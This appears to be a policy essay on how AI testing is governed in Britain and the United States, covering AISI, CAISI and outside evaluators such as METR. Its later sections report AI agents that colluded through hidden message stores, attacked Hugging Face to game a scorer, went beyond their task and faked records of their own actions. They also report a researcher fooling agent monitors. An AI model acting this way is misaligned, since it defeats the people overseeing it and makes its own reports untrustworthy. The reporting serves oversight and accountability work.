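AISI's most substantial publication is its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of testing. The government released it on 18 December 2025 and described it in the *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) as the institute's first public overview of how the most advanced systems were changing.

In 2023 models succeeded at fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, which need less than a year's experience, and by 2025 they succeeded at about half. That year a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time, which typically requires ten years of experience. Success on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from below 5% to above 40% over the same period. In biology and chemistry, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperformed experts with doctorates at answering open-ended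 questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment had failed.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology cautioned that such figures came from controlled tests and were neither a forecast nor an assessment of real-world risk. No model had shown harmful spontaneous behaviour in AISI's tests, although there were early signs of the abilities a model would need to act on its own.

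At least one of the report's figures went out of date almost immediately. The report estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* disclosed in May 2026 that the institute's internal estimate had been 4.7 months by February. By May, two new models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both trends. A minister who can telephone the institute would have learned this sooner than an MP who relied on the published report.

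### Why its defenders do not want powers

Supporters argue first that AISI gets more access through trust than it would through a law. A company that submits a model gets expert testing, informed by intelligence it could not obtain elsewhere, and can fix faults before criminals find them. If the same testers could block the release, the company would have a reason to show them only what the law required and to dispute every finding. Britain is also in a weak position to compel developers, since no major one is based there. A minister told the Lords in June 2026 that AISI had early access because developers respected it.

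The access to Mythos Preview supports this argument, as do the fixes companies make after AISI's tests. But Britain has never tried compulsion, so it has no evidence that a legal duty would have produced less. Under a voluntary system, we also learn most about the companies that grant access, because a developer with something to hide can decline.

Scientists without powers can also stay out of politics. The *Trends Report* let AISI publish alarming figures without making policy recommendations. The institute has survived a change of governing party and three prime ministers, and a body more closely tied to one of them might not have.

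The separation is limited, however. Until September 2026 Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. That summer, AISI's advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* described a workplace with "direct lines to No. 10". This closeness helps AISI inform ministers quickly, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether AISI chose a subject for scientific reasons or because the Prime Minister was interested in it.

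Lastly, supporters say that elected ministers should decide how much risk the country accepts. Sunak said that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" and that assessment was a job for democratic institutions. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, argued in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that laws need people who understand what they are inspecting, and recalled that Parliament's early nineteenth-century laws to protect child workers achieved little until the state created a factory inspectorate in 1833.

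The comparison supports only part of the case for AISI. Those inspectors enforced an act of Parliament and could enter a mill without the owner's permission, whereas AISI has the expertise but no right of entry. Ministers also control less of the decision than the argument implies. They can warn businesses, pay for better defences or propose a law, but according to the Society for Computers and Law, the Commons business committee found that they lack powers to halt unsafe development or deployment.

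### The statutory footing that never came

The government once intended to change this. In November 2024 Kyle told a Financial Times conference that a bill the following year would make the companies' voluntary agreements legally binding. He said the bill would also turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which would have given it some distance from ministers.

No such bill appeared. In July 2025 an MP asked whether Kyle planned to give AISI statutory powers. His junior minister, Clark, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and did not mention the institute (Clark 2025, *AI Security Institute*). That approach may suit a medical tool or a hiring program, but an unreleased frontier model has no point of use for a sector regulator to watch.

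Ministers were still giving much the same answer in June 2026, when a peer asked about "the promised AI Bill". By October Narayan was saying the government would legislate wherever necessary. The bill the business committee proposed in November would give the new powers to a separate regulator, not to AISI.

Parliament could give AISI a statutory footing without giving it powers of compulsion, though the debate often treats the two as one. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research, exists under a 2022 act, and its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) went to Parliament because that act requires it. A similar act for AISI could set its purpose and require it to report every year without letting it demand anything from developers. People who value voluntary access would have little reason to oppose that. They might object that AISI's founders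 designed it to work like a start-up inside government, and that a minister can redirect it towards a new threat faster than Parliament can amend an act. But the same freedom allowed one minister to drop a subject from its work and a prime minister to move it to another department.

### Fable 5 and Mythos in the House of Lords

On 16 June 2026 the Lords discussed Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that AISI had tested before launch. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a peer said that the institute had found ways around their safeguards and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The peer asked whether the minister would now accept that voluntary cooperation was insufficient and give AISI a legal power to delay or prevent a launch.

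The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models, and she did not dispute the peer's account of what it had found. She said AISI had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators, and that many basic precautions would make the new capabilities less effective. On legislation, she said sector regulators were best placed to understand the risks in their own fields. When another peer asked whether the government had checked that Anthropic was fixing a weakness, she spoke of AISI's good relationships with developers and the feedback it gives them.

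Releasing a model with a known weakness does not by itself show that testing failed. AISI has found serious weaknesses in every leading model it has tested, so a ban on releasing models with weaknesses would have kept all of them off the market. To judge this case, the Lords needed to know how serious the weaknesses were and whether Anthropic had fixed them before launch. The minister described AISI's relationship with Anthropic but answered neither question, though she could probably have answered both in general terms without helping an attacker.

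By then both models had been shut down worldwide, as the minister confirmed. One peer said the White House had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to withdraw them from anyone who was not a US citizen. Britain had examined the models in advance but, unlike the United States, could only give advice.

### Losing access and getting it back

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that Anthropic had let American bodies test the model beforehand but had, for the first time, left AISI out of testing for a new model. De Zoete wrote to a Commons committee chair that Anthropic had not given access to any organisation outside the United States. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described fears in Britain that Washington would become the only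 reviewer of frontier models.

Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro, citing Politico's unnamed sources, reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director in Washington had asked both companies to withhold their models from AISI until American testers had finished. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, Washington had applied it unevenly or very quickly, because AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month.

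Access returned in October. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* relayed a report in The Telegraph that the White House had reversed course after lobbying by Narayan. That account also attributed the loss of Mythos 5.1 to the American request, although earlier reports had presented the refusal as Anthropic's own decision. Narayan announced on 12 October that AISI was testing new models but named only Gemini 4 Argon, so it remained unclear whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express noted that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

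These six weeks weaken the argument from trust. AISI had tested Anthropic's models for years, had given the company useful findings and had not tried to punish it, yet it still did not get access to Mythos 5.1. If the Telegraph's account is right, a minister had to persuade another government before access was restored, so AISI's scientific reputation helped indirectly at most. Narayan acknowledged the weakness, saying that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

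It is less clear that legal powers would have helped. A British act could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company facing a conflicting request from the White House might sell it elsewhere first. The threat of losing British sales would have been weaker still for Mythos 5.1, which only selected partners could use. A statute would at least have forced the company to refuse openly. Under the voluntary arrangement, MPs had to piece together what had happened from a letter, unnamed officials and newspaper reports.

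### How far other countries share the design

Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have set up institutes broadly similar to AISI. Japan's opened in February 2024 inside a government agency that promotes information technology. It too relies on cooperation, and it publishes guides on how to evaluate and attack AI systems. Australia took advice from Leung before opening its institute in 2026. AISI announced that it and the Australian institute agreed in May to share research findings and good practice.

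Few of these bodies have anything like AISI's access. None of them received Mythos Preview in April 2026, though several also lacked enforcement powers. AISI's size, expertise and early start probably explain its access more than its lack of powers does. Burnham has since offered other countries the use of AISI's staff and skills. A small government may learn about a frontier model faster that way than by asking the developer for its own copy.

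## The case for testing directed by the executive in Washington

The American testing centre has no more legal power over developers than AISI has. But it is part of a government that controls exports of American technology and that used export law in June 2026 to take two of the world's most capable models out of service. People who want the President's staff to direct the testing argue that the worst risks from AI concern national security, that some of the evidence is classified, and that only the executive can act within days.

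### Three names in three years

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, opened the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions. The institute reached its first agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*, the two memorandums of understanding gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. It also planned to work with its British counterpart on feedback to the companies. The British institute had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June and shared its results with the American institute.

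President Trump repealed Biden's order within hours of taking office in January 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The AI Safety Institute survived, but in June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick presented this as a break with "censorship and regulations", but FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found its main job more or less unchanged. The centre would still test models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses, write voluntary standards with industry, make agreements with companies and coordinate testing across government. Lutnick also wanted it to look for malign foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems and to defend American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.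 The last task is an odd one for a testing body, since other governments may want to use its findings to justify regulation.

CAISI had become CAISSI by 12 October 2026, following an executive order of late September. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that Trump had told the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The center's work seems to have changed less than its name. In June 2025 NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research on "commercial AI systems". NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the description almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The order covers non-statutory documents, TechRadar noted, so a name that Congress had written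 into law might have survived it.

Congress has not established the centre by statute and only funds it year by year. For fiscal 2026 it appropriated up to $10 million, the same as in each of the previous two years, although AI models became far more capable over that period.

The public may learn little when nobody has a duty to report, as the centre's companion body shows. NIST set up this body in 2024 as a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations to advise on measuring AI safety, and it grew to about 280 members. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

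### Why the White House wants the testers close

A tester assessing whether a model endangers the electricity grid needs to know how well the grid's operators defend it and what hostile states can already do. Much of that information is secret. A private evaluator would need clearance to see it, and a scientific agency has no authority over the departments that hold it. The President's staff can bring together the testers, the intelligence services and the officials who protect government networks.

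Officials also want time to prepare. An administration official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that any model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos would have to go through the administration first, so that the government could strengthen its own defences. On this view, pre-deployment testing is partly a way to warn the government of new threats. Publishing the results early could undo that benefit, because attackers would read them too.

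Trump has put the argument from presidential authority more bluntly. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV.

The need for secrecy is a good reason for the government to have its own cleared testers, and the need for speed is a good reason for an emergency power. Neither requires Congress to stay out, since it could pass an act that lets officials stop a release within hours and requires them to explain the decision afterwards, in a closed session if necessary.

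### How the government stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using AI in cyber defence. A week earlier, Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for companies and government to work together on frontier releases. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the Fable launch several times and met no objection.

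On Thursday evening Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it was unlikely to raise a false alarm. At least five other companies contacted the administration that evening or the next morning. On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., less than a day after Amazon's call, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

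The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even one who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick signed the order, but the pressure came from several parts of the administration. In one call, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that Amodei was making a bad decision. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, also reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said officials had asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that the administration had acted reluctantly after he refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that nobody had previously warned the company of a national security threat. Both accounts could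 be true if officials pressed for a withdrawal without explaining how serious they thought the danger was.

The two sides also disagreed about the evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that night, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. It said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The statement did not mention that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic acknowledged this on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and added that every other model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

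Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with the report, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day. According to Nolan, Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the technique. Such use would have made the case far stronger, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

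### The legal power and how the order ended

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. Commerce had often sent such letters to firms selling chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation about goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

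Mayer Brown thought that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but knew of no precedent for responding with a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although Commerce had concluded in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software was not one. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have it. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to strike the order down. The government withdrew the order before the end of the month, so the court may never have to decide.

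Commerce did not publish the letter when it sent it, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) had to infer the likely statute from press reports. The article warned that such private, one-off orders leave industry and the public "in the dark" about the threat.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. He wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (quoted in Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). No statute requires a developer to obtain such approval.

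Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks dangerous requests. It stopped Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think this of the original safeguards, its testers were much less alarmed than the officials who ordered the shutdown.

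The episode is good evidence that the executive can act fast, but weaker evidence for testing under executive direction, because a company's phone call prompted the decision to impose controls three days after a launch to which the government had not objected. CAISI's testing appears to have mattered more in ending the controls than in imposing them. Defenders may reply that officials could not wait for a careful study while the public was using a dangerous model. They may add that secret evidence could have justified the haste, but outsiders cannot check that.

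On the day of the partial exemption, another company, evidently OpenAI with GPT-5.6, limited its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. "This is a de-facto licensing regime," a person familiar with the matter told Axios. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, feared that companies would become less open with the government about their models. Anthropic promised to become more open, offering earlier access, technical staff to work beside government evaluators and computing power for government tests. But it had just lost its best product for 18 days and had a strong incentive to make such offers, so they are weak evidence of what it would have shared freely.

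Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block a release. It wanted that power to come from a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The plan to move CAISSI's leaders

On 12 October 2026, CNA carried a Reuters summary of a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Cairncross's office had reportedly asked developers in September to withhold models from AISI. Six months before the planned move was reported, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official cited coordination problems with Commerce and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. The report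 did not name the three officials.

Trump had also created a separate body, the Super Intelligence Force, eight days earlier. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* lists its other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. None of the four leaders is from the Commerce Department.

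The Force has 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to advanced AI, including on cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how companies report breaches. If the period began with the announcement, it ends at the start of February 2027, though Trump may extend the work or pass it to another body. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump linked the Force to the voluntary accord that company leaders had signed at the White House days earlier. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody knew what authority he would have or whether he would review the most advanced models.

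### What Congress could still find out

The effect on Congress depends on which part of the White House receives the staff. Congress created both Kratsios's and Cairncross's offices by statute, and the Senate confirms their directors. Kratsios testified to the House Science Committee twice in 2026. If either office received the staff, a committee could therefore still question its director and summon the three officials.

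Congress might have more trouble getting answers. Presidents of both parties have claimed that their closest advisers are immune from orders to testify. Federal district judges rejected the claim in 2008 and 2019, but both disputes were settled before a higher court ruled on it. Wiles would count as a close adviser, but three technical officials probably would not. Kratsios both runs his office and advises the President personally, so the White House could try to stop him from discussing that advice.

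Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request documents from the Commerce Department, although it may withhold classified material, trade secrets and internal advice. The act also covers Kratsios's office, but not the President's immediate staff, including the chief of staff. Their papers fall under the Presidential Records Act, which generally keeps them closed to public requests until at least five years after the President leaves office. The public could therefore request a test report held by Commerce or the science office, but not a copy in Wiles's files.

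Executive privilege, the President's claim to keep some communications confidential, would matter most for the test results. Any agency can claim a fairly weak privilege for its internal deliberations, but this does not normally protect facts such as a model's test scores. A stronger privilege covers communications that the President's White House advisers write or request when preparing advice for him, and it can protect a whole document, including the facts in it. If CAISSI's leaders wrote their assessments at those advisers' request, the White House would have a better argument for withholding even the scores. However, courts have developed these rules mainly in cases brought by prosecutors and private litigants, and most disputes with Congress end in bargaining.

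### The AI Security and Innovation Act

In June 2026, the month of the export order, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to write the centre into law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored it with support from both parties. A draft of 16 June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would place the centre inside NIST and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Its director would test American and foreign models and make voluntary agreements with developers, but would have no power to regulate or enforce. The director would also have a seat in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. This would give the testers much of the closeness to the President that the White House wants, while leaving them in Commerce. However, the draft does not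 clearly prevent a president from borrowing the centre's senior staff.

The main reporting duty is in subsection (h). Each year, within 90 days of the President's budget, the Commerce Secretary would have to send the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee a report containing:

- the centre's budget for the year;
- information about its required consultations with the science office, the energy, defence and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies;
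- a description of any goals, priorities and metrics for judging its work;
- an assessment of how American systems compare with those of foreign adversaries, of gaps in the centre's staff, and of new AI capabilities that may affect national or economic security.

A Secretary could meet all these requirements without telling Congress which models the centre had tested, what it had found or whether the developer had fixed the fault. The clause on new capabilities comes closest to requiring this information, but a general description would satisfy it. Under the clause on metrics, the Secretary must say how the centre will measure its work but need not report the measurements.

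Other provisions give officials more discretion. The director "may" publish evaluations, so the administration's decision to stop publishing them in June 2026 would have been lawful under this bill. The Secretary may study whether the centre needs more authority or money, or a different place within Commerce, and would have to send any such study to Congress within 30 days. The director would still have to publish any standards the centre produced and, within 180 days, a definition of the frontier systems it covers.

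The bill would make the centre more secretive about company information. Anything a developer shared with the centre would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and the centre could not publish it without the developer's consent. No government could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. These protections would encourage companies to volunteer information, for the reasons AISI's supporters give, but they would also prevent a regulator from acting on a danger that a company had disclosed to the testers. The whole section of the bill would expire after five years.

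Most of the argument in committee was about money. The bill authorises $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice the current appropriation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reported that Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, which would bring the centre to roughly AISI's level of funding, but then withdrew the amendment. He said nobody yet knew the right amount and expected a better idea by the time the bill was ready for the full House. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, said in remarks the committee published that the figure should perhaps be higher than the amendments proposed, but that he did not want to endanger the bill's progress.

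Obernolte also proposed, then withdrew, an amendment to lift the limit of 15 technical experts the centre could hire outside normal civil service rules. The draft would let the centre pay them up to the Vice President's salary, which is still far below what AI companies offer.

A month later Kratsios told the committee that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", and that without them it would struggle to recruit people who could earn much more in industry. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, would have supported the $100 million amendment. The chairman, the sponsor, the leading Democrat and the President's science adviser all wanted more money for the centre, but the bill still authorised $20 million. That sum was a ceiling, and Congress would still have to appropriate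 the money.

The bill, now H.R. 9363, had not reached a vote of the full House at the time of that July hearing. Obernolte had also put a provision for the centre in a broader draft law on AI. In the Senate, the Future of AI Innovation Act would authorise the centre to develop voluntary standards, benchmarks and transparency guidelines with industry, and to set up testbeds with the national laboratories. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell first introduced it in 2024, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved it. Its supporters hoped to attach it to that year's defence bill but failed after several Republicans objected, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*. One of the objectors, Ted Cruz, now chairs the committee, which would normally consider Obernolte's bill if the House passed it. Young and Cantwell reintroduced their bill in February 2026. Any bill that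 has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

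## The case for outside evaluators admitted by agreement

Outside evaluators can start work without waiting for Congress or Parliament to act. They negotiate access with a developer, test its models or check its reasoning, and publish what their agreement allows. Until recently they mostly worked remotely, on one model at a time, shortly before its release. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company with access close to an employee's.

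### Who the evaluators are

METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, and became a separate organisation in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's early work with developers was informal. It had piloted evaluation procedures with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, but without formal arrangements or commitments of access. Repeated work made these relations closer, and when METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, the company supplied unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

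In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. CNBC (2026) reported that METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff and that its contributions for 2024 totalled $13.6 million. The two funding figures are not strictly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but its *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them.

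Apollo Research, based in Britain, studies whether models might secretly work against their developers. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argued in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* that without hard constraints, even a careful company could convince itself to cut its tests short to keep up with competitors. Redwood Research has joined METR in two investigations of OpenAI. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, wrote a virology test. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists it among the three most common public benchmarks in developers' own assessments of biological risk.

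Commercial firms have entered the field too. The consultancy Accenture bought Faculty, a specialist AI company, in 2026, and Anthropic named Faculty's team its first embedded evaluator that September. Irregular, a security company, tests models' hacking abilities. Vals AI, which measures how well models do industry-specific work, grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year and raised $40 million.

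### What they have done with their access

An evaluator that several developers trust can compare them, which no developer's own safety team can do. For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and saw private information about how each company used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its donors, says that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

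Two months later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently for days before the company noticed. The warning was specific and METR published it in time for companies to act on it, but one event does not prove that METR's method works.

Companies had also told METR privately about incidents involving their agents, and METR used these accounts in the report. A developer might hesitate to volunteer the same information to an enforcer, for the reasons AISI's supporters give.

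Access to a company's internal systems lets outside evaluators run tests they could not run with only the finished product. In March 2026 a METR researcher finished three weeks inside Anthropic, attacking the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of a model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find this very hard because they reason in writing, so the monitors would detect their plans, whereas the researcher's notes and brainstorming were not monitored.

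### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

On 29 July 2026 METR and OpenAI agreed the terms of an investigation into the July attack. Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, went to OpenAI's offices that evening with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. They published their findings four weeks later.

The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model uses a known flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw did not let anyone in. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but the agents found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files.

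Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had cheated to get its flag. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to evade, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

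The agents' written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board quickly joined in anyway. Some also practised falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained successful small-scale fakes.

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back for a third visit with a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted these. The investigators questioned nine of its researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which the company had withdrawn from research use.

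Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack. The investigators warned that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers and that their work was difficult to check.

OpenAI also chose the period the inquiry covered, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the unauthorised message boards its agents had used in training since May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Of the seven agreed questions, six resembled ones METR had already proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. METR had also wanted investigators to ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misconduct and whether the developer's planned remedies would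 work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The agreement left out those questions, along with the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation, so readers learned a great deal about what the agents did but very little about whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000, and presumably used nearly all of it to read transcripts. That amount is large relative to METR's 2024 income, but METR could not have used it to pay salaries.

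OpenAI's control over the text matters more. The company could redact anything not already public, except the broad scope and terms of the engagement. It allowed 30 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators' private report to OpenAI had contained more than 100, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They stated that no redaction had removed anything important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented.

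In a footnote, the evaluators disclosed that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions. The admission shows how an evaluator can soften a report without anyone demanding a change. One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, blamed only OpenAI, for imposing "extremely restrictive terms". The reader wanted evaluators to have the kind of access that American crash investigators have, by law if companies would not grant it.

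### Two pledges and a one-page accord

Dario Amodei made Anthropic's pledge on 12 September 2026, in an essay that called for slower AI development and listed embedded evaluators as the first step. He wrote that these evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", as quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

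On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The one-page document has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it leaves each company responsible for developing its own technology safely.

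The accord calls for a company to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Auditing and evaluating are different jobs, and a company could presumably comply by having an outsider either test one model or check its safety practices as a whole. Reuters found nothing in the accord about how the reviews should work. The signatories did not settle who counts as independent, what the outsider may see, who pays, who receives the findings or what happens if the findings are bad. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed, but the detailed terms that have since become public come from Anthropic and OpenAI.

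### The terms on offer

Anthropic published its three-tier scheme on 15 October. An evaluator in the lowest tier carries out a narrowly defined investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. In the middle tier, the evaluator receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it may publicly challenge. In the top tier, the evaluator also gets access like an employee's. Reuters reported that SecureBio was in the lowest tier and METR in the highest.

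Six METR staff have desks at Anthropic, company computers and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, according to Clubic, a French technology site. The METR team cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture (the design of the networks). Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it says it will usually try to share such details, after an internal review, if an assessment needs them.

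METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can require redactions only within narrow categories fixed in advance. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, privileged information and certain architectural details among them. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what was redacted. In return, the team has signed binding confidentiality agreements, and METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see its material.

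This comes close to what evaluators had asked for. The day before, METR had proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, prompt publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. In September, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had backed a public letter that also called for protection from retaliation.

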